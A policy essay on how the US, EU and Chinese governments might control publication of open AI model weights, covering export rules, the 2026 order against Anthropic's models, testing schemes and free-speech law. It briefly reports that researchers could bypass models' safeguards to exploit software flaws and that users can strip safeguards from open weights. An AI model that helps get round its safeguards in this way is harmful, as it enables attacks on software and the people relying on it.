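In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control weights. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued what became known as the diffusion rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies would need a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if the model's training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took.

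Weights that anyone could download needed no licence. Neither did closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Restricting a closed model's weights achieves little when better weights are freely available. But this second exemption meant that a closed model would be controlled only until open models surpassed it. If open models lagged by four months, a closed model that led the field would have become exempt about four months later.

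The rule could not have stopped anyone from publishing a precursor model, and it might have encouraged publication. It covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled hardware unless the developer made them public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this exemption gave countries facing the controls a reason to favour open models.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios indicated that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

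### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

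Two weeks later a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers regained access the next day, according to the newsletter Zero In. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

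The June order's speed is its most useful feature for a ban on superintelligence. With open models four months behind closed ones, a law that takes six months to become binding would come after superintelligence is already public, while a letter to one company takes effect the same evening. If Commerce knew that an American developer was about to publish a precursor model, it could at least try to stop the upload that day.

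The letter's legal basis is shaky, though. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers an ordinary customer in Canada typing a question. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests some legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

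Export controls are in one way easier to apply to weights than to Fable access, because a Fable customer never sees the weights, while anyone who downloads a model has the technology itself. Harvard Law Review says that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. But the export regulations do not cover widely disseminated software, so a developer could argue that publishing weights to the whole world immediately takes them outside the regulations. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case before the upload than after, provided it knew the upload was coming. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add models of concern to a holding category on its control list, defined by technical parameters, so that developers would know in advance which ones might need a licence.

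### Testing that leaves out open models

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a framework for the tests. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. The White House did not publish the framework, and which models it covered was still unclear in October, according to *The Many Open Questions*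 (Conner, 2026).

For a later ban, this is backwards, because a bad test result for an open model is of little use after release. MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, agrees with the industry that banning open models would be "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to excuse their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. Users can remove any safeguards a developer adds, which is a reason to test the model without them.

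Xinhua adds that open models might lose this exemption and have to undergo review if their capabilities jump. It also reports that some industry representatives thought it risky to skip the review even though it is voluntary. Informal pressure of this kind can work on a company that depends on the government's goodwill, but it would be less effective against a small developer with little to lose or a developer based in China.

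### Discouraging the use of Chinese models

In July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. Four months later, officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

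By 20 November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a much milder measure, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to disclose it on their websites. Airbnb, for example, runs a customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

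Disclosure would have no effect at the moment of release. It might eventually make publishing less rewarding for Chinese developers, but a group secretly working on a precursor model would not disclose its work.

Restricting downloads would be harder. Peter Harrell, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, doubts that courts would let the government ban merely downloading the weights, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Courts might treat the weights as exempt "information". The government has a stronger legal position where an American host needs a contract with Moonshot to serve Kimi K3. Cutting off such hosts would inconvenience ordinary customers far more than someone who can run the model on a private cluster.

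The reasons officials give for acting also fit a superintelligence ban poorly. They object that Chinese companies copied American models and that American businesses may come to depend on the copies. According to an essay in Just Security, using national security law to protect a company's intellectual property is "a clear abuse" of that law. Even if the government won that argument, a rule against copied models would still let a developer publish a precursor to superintelligence that it had built without copying another model.

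### The European Union's duties and powers

The European Union's AI Act already applies to the strongest open models. It exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold before counting any post-training. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

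Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that developers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and report serious incidents. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

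A recall order would not reach copies people have already downloaded. Incident reports on an open model are also less informative because its developer cannot see how people use it. Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

The Act gives the Commission one opportunity to intervene before publication. A developer must notify it within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, which may happen during training. If the Commission were alarmed, it could then evaluate the model and try to restrict it. But developers don't need its approval to publish, and its authority covers only the European market. If a Chinese developer withheld a model from Europe but published it elsewhere, Europeans would have copies within a day.

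### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials had considered stronger measures. In July the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

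The draft that followed on 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Because these entries depend on a model's data and customers, a general-purpose commercial model could come very close to superintelligence without falling under either.

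The draft treats deploying a restricted model overseas as an export but does not cover API access. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to block precursor weights before publication, which neither the American framework nor the AI Act does. It is unknown how often officials would refuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine.

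Some transfers have required advance registration since the day China released its draft controls on AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Nineteen days after the draft came out, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the world.

The Chinese government hardly needs a new law to block the release of weights. It already requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

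### Where export controls can work

Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place that everyone has to pass through and that a government can close, and each of these measures can be tested by whether it acts at one. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint in June, because every user of Fable had to reach the model through them or through an approved partner.

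Applied to a precursor model, the test gives different answers before and after publication:

| Where a government acts | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can forbid the release | Can forbid only the next release |
| Sites that host downloads | Can tell them to refuse the files | Can remove some copies, but not private ones |
| Cloud companies and large data centres | Can limit the training of new models | Can still limit large-scale use and further training |
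| Privately owned small clusters | Nothing to find yet | Can do little without very intrusive searches |

Large data centres are the only chokepoint that remains largely effective after weights are published, which is why MIRI's draft relies on them. Controlling them does little if the last step to superintelligence needs little compute.

An export control would also require the developer either to get a licence for the whole world or to check who each recipient was. Another essay in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access, and favours deciding model by model. That would suit precursor controls well enough, since almost all open models could stay unrestricted while officials examined the few near the frontier. For those few, a licence requirement would in effect ban publication unless the government approved the release.

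### One country that permits release

A developer in any country can publish weights for users everywhere. The June order seemed to confirm how little one government can do about this. The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised borderless access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser think neither release was a coincidence and conclude that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying others its models. R Street's *Model Panic* argues similarly that closing off one provider may change only "who can use it easily".

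The timing may have been deliberate, but GLM-5.2 did not replace what Commerce had cut off. CAISI rated it level with a six-month-old closed model. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while "comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere". The argument is more convincing for everyday office work than for the hacking abilities that had alarmed officials, which open models did not approach until September.

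An American rule alone would achieve very little, because nearly all the strongest open models are Chinese. Schiffer, in Just Security, expects that shutting down American open models would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese ones and would probably not slow China down.

A joint rule by the United States and China would cover far more, because the two countries have received about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Several of the countries that might publish in their place also depend on Chinese weights. Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and Rio's model all build on Qwen. If Beijing stopped new releases, these projects could keep using the weights they already have, but they would have to find newer ones elsewhere or train their own.

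Independent developers in France, Japan and elsewhere could carry on from further behind. Suppose that one of them has a tenth of the computing power of the leading laboratories, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. It could then reproduce what the leaders can do today in

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

At the 20-fold rate that Scher later guessed, the wait would be about nine months. A joint American and Chinese rule would give other governments some time to join, but a ban meant to last for decades would need nearly all of them.

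### Whether publication is protected speech

Unlike Chinese developers, American developers can invoke the First Amendment against controls on publishing weights. During the encryption dispute of the 1990s, a federal court held that the First Amendment covers source code, and the government stopped treating encryption software as a munition. The newsletter polispandit calls this the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights.

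*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights, and that the government could license models somewhat as it already certifies aircraft and approves drugs. If these papers are right, a ban on publishing weights would be easier to defend in court than the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, which target algorithms.

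An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a strong claim to the fullest protection because they are models of "pure speech", made from human expression and producing more of it. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that they serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary.

The government might well meet that standard if tests had shown that a model could help kill thousands of people. The standard would be harder to meet for a precursor model, because officials would be asking a judge to suppress weights that had not yet done anything dangerous on the grounds that somebody might improve them with a method not yet invented. Nesov's argument about latent capability is a good reason for caution but would be poor evidence in court.

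*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. American courts have allowed film licensing, for example, when the censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. A scheme for weights could include the same protections, and a delay of a few weeks would do most developers little harm. The difficulty would again be the burden of proof, which supporters of early control want to place on the developer.

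### Open models as strategic assets

Governments that have such powers may not want to use them. Petropoulos and colleagues find that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting open AI, and that the US government treats it as geostrategically valuable.

China has the most to gain from open releases at present. Its leading companies are short of chips, so they struggle to serve customers and train new models at once, and publishing weights lets other people supply the hardware. Webster adds that open releases attract investors and talent, bring business to Chinese cloud companies and undercut the high prices of American rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy with Huawei's in telecoms, because the companies give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from the resulting dependence. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests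 to many models, shows the strategy's success. Chinese open models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

The commitment is less firm than these figures suggest. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability in that speech, and ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Enthusiasm in Washington is limited too. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's 24-page August technology strategy does not mention open weights or open-source software.

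These governments have been deciding about models that their rivals could already match, and a developer that gives away such a model gives up little and wins customers. If a model could automate much of AI research, releasing it would give every rival with more chips the same advantage.

### What Washington and Beijing might both want

Each government has selfish reasons to keep its most capable weights from the other, and neither wants terrorists to have them. Amodei sees biological weapons as one fear they share. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually turn Beijing against open releases, but considers it unlikely that the Party will fear dissidents using open models, which is the more popular theory. Anyone organising a revolt would still have to reach people through platforms the state monitors closely.

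Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying NVIDIA's H200 chips after Washington had approved limited sales, although the H200 was better than the domestic alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as evidence that China is not developing AI as fast as it can. It could equally show that Beijing is willing to go slower now to depend less on American chips later, and a government with that aim might still want to publish model weights.

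American and Chinese interests diverge most when one country is slightly behind. Suppose an American company has a precursor model and keeps it private, and a Chinese company reaches the same level four months later. If the Chinese company published its weights, the Americans would gain little and lose much of their commercial advantage. The danger would come from everyone else who downloaded the weights, and it would threaten China too. To stop the release, Beijing would have to judge that this danger outweighed the benefit before anyone had demonstrated it. The United States would face the same temptation if it were behind.

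An agreement not to publish weights above some capability level would at least be easy to monitor, because everyone can see a public release, whereas inspectors have to search for a secret training run. Each side could keep its models and go on competing, so neither would have to accept a ban on superintelligence first. But a breach would become visible only when it was irreversible, so both governments would have to control their companies beforehand and agree on penalties severe enough to make each government do so. Theft would remain a problem, and so would deliberate leaks that a government could blame on hackers.

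China and the United States seem to share an interest in controlling the release of weights, but they may act on it too late. China's draft licence and America's June order show that both governments will consider acting when they see a threat to their own security. Neither has yet stopped a developer from publishing a leading open model, and by the time a model alarms both governments, its weights may already be on Hugging Face.
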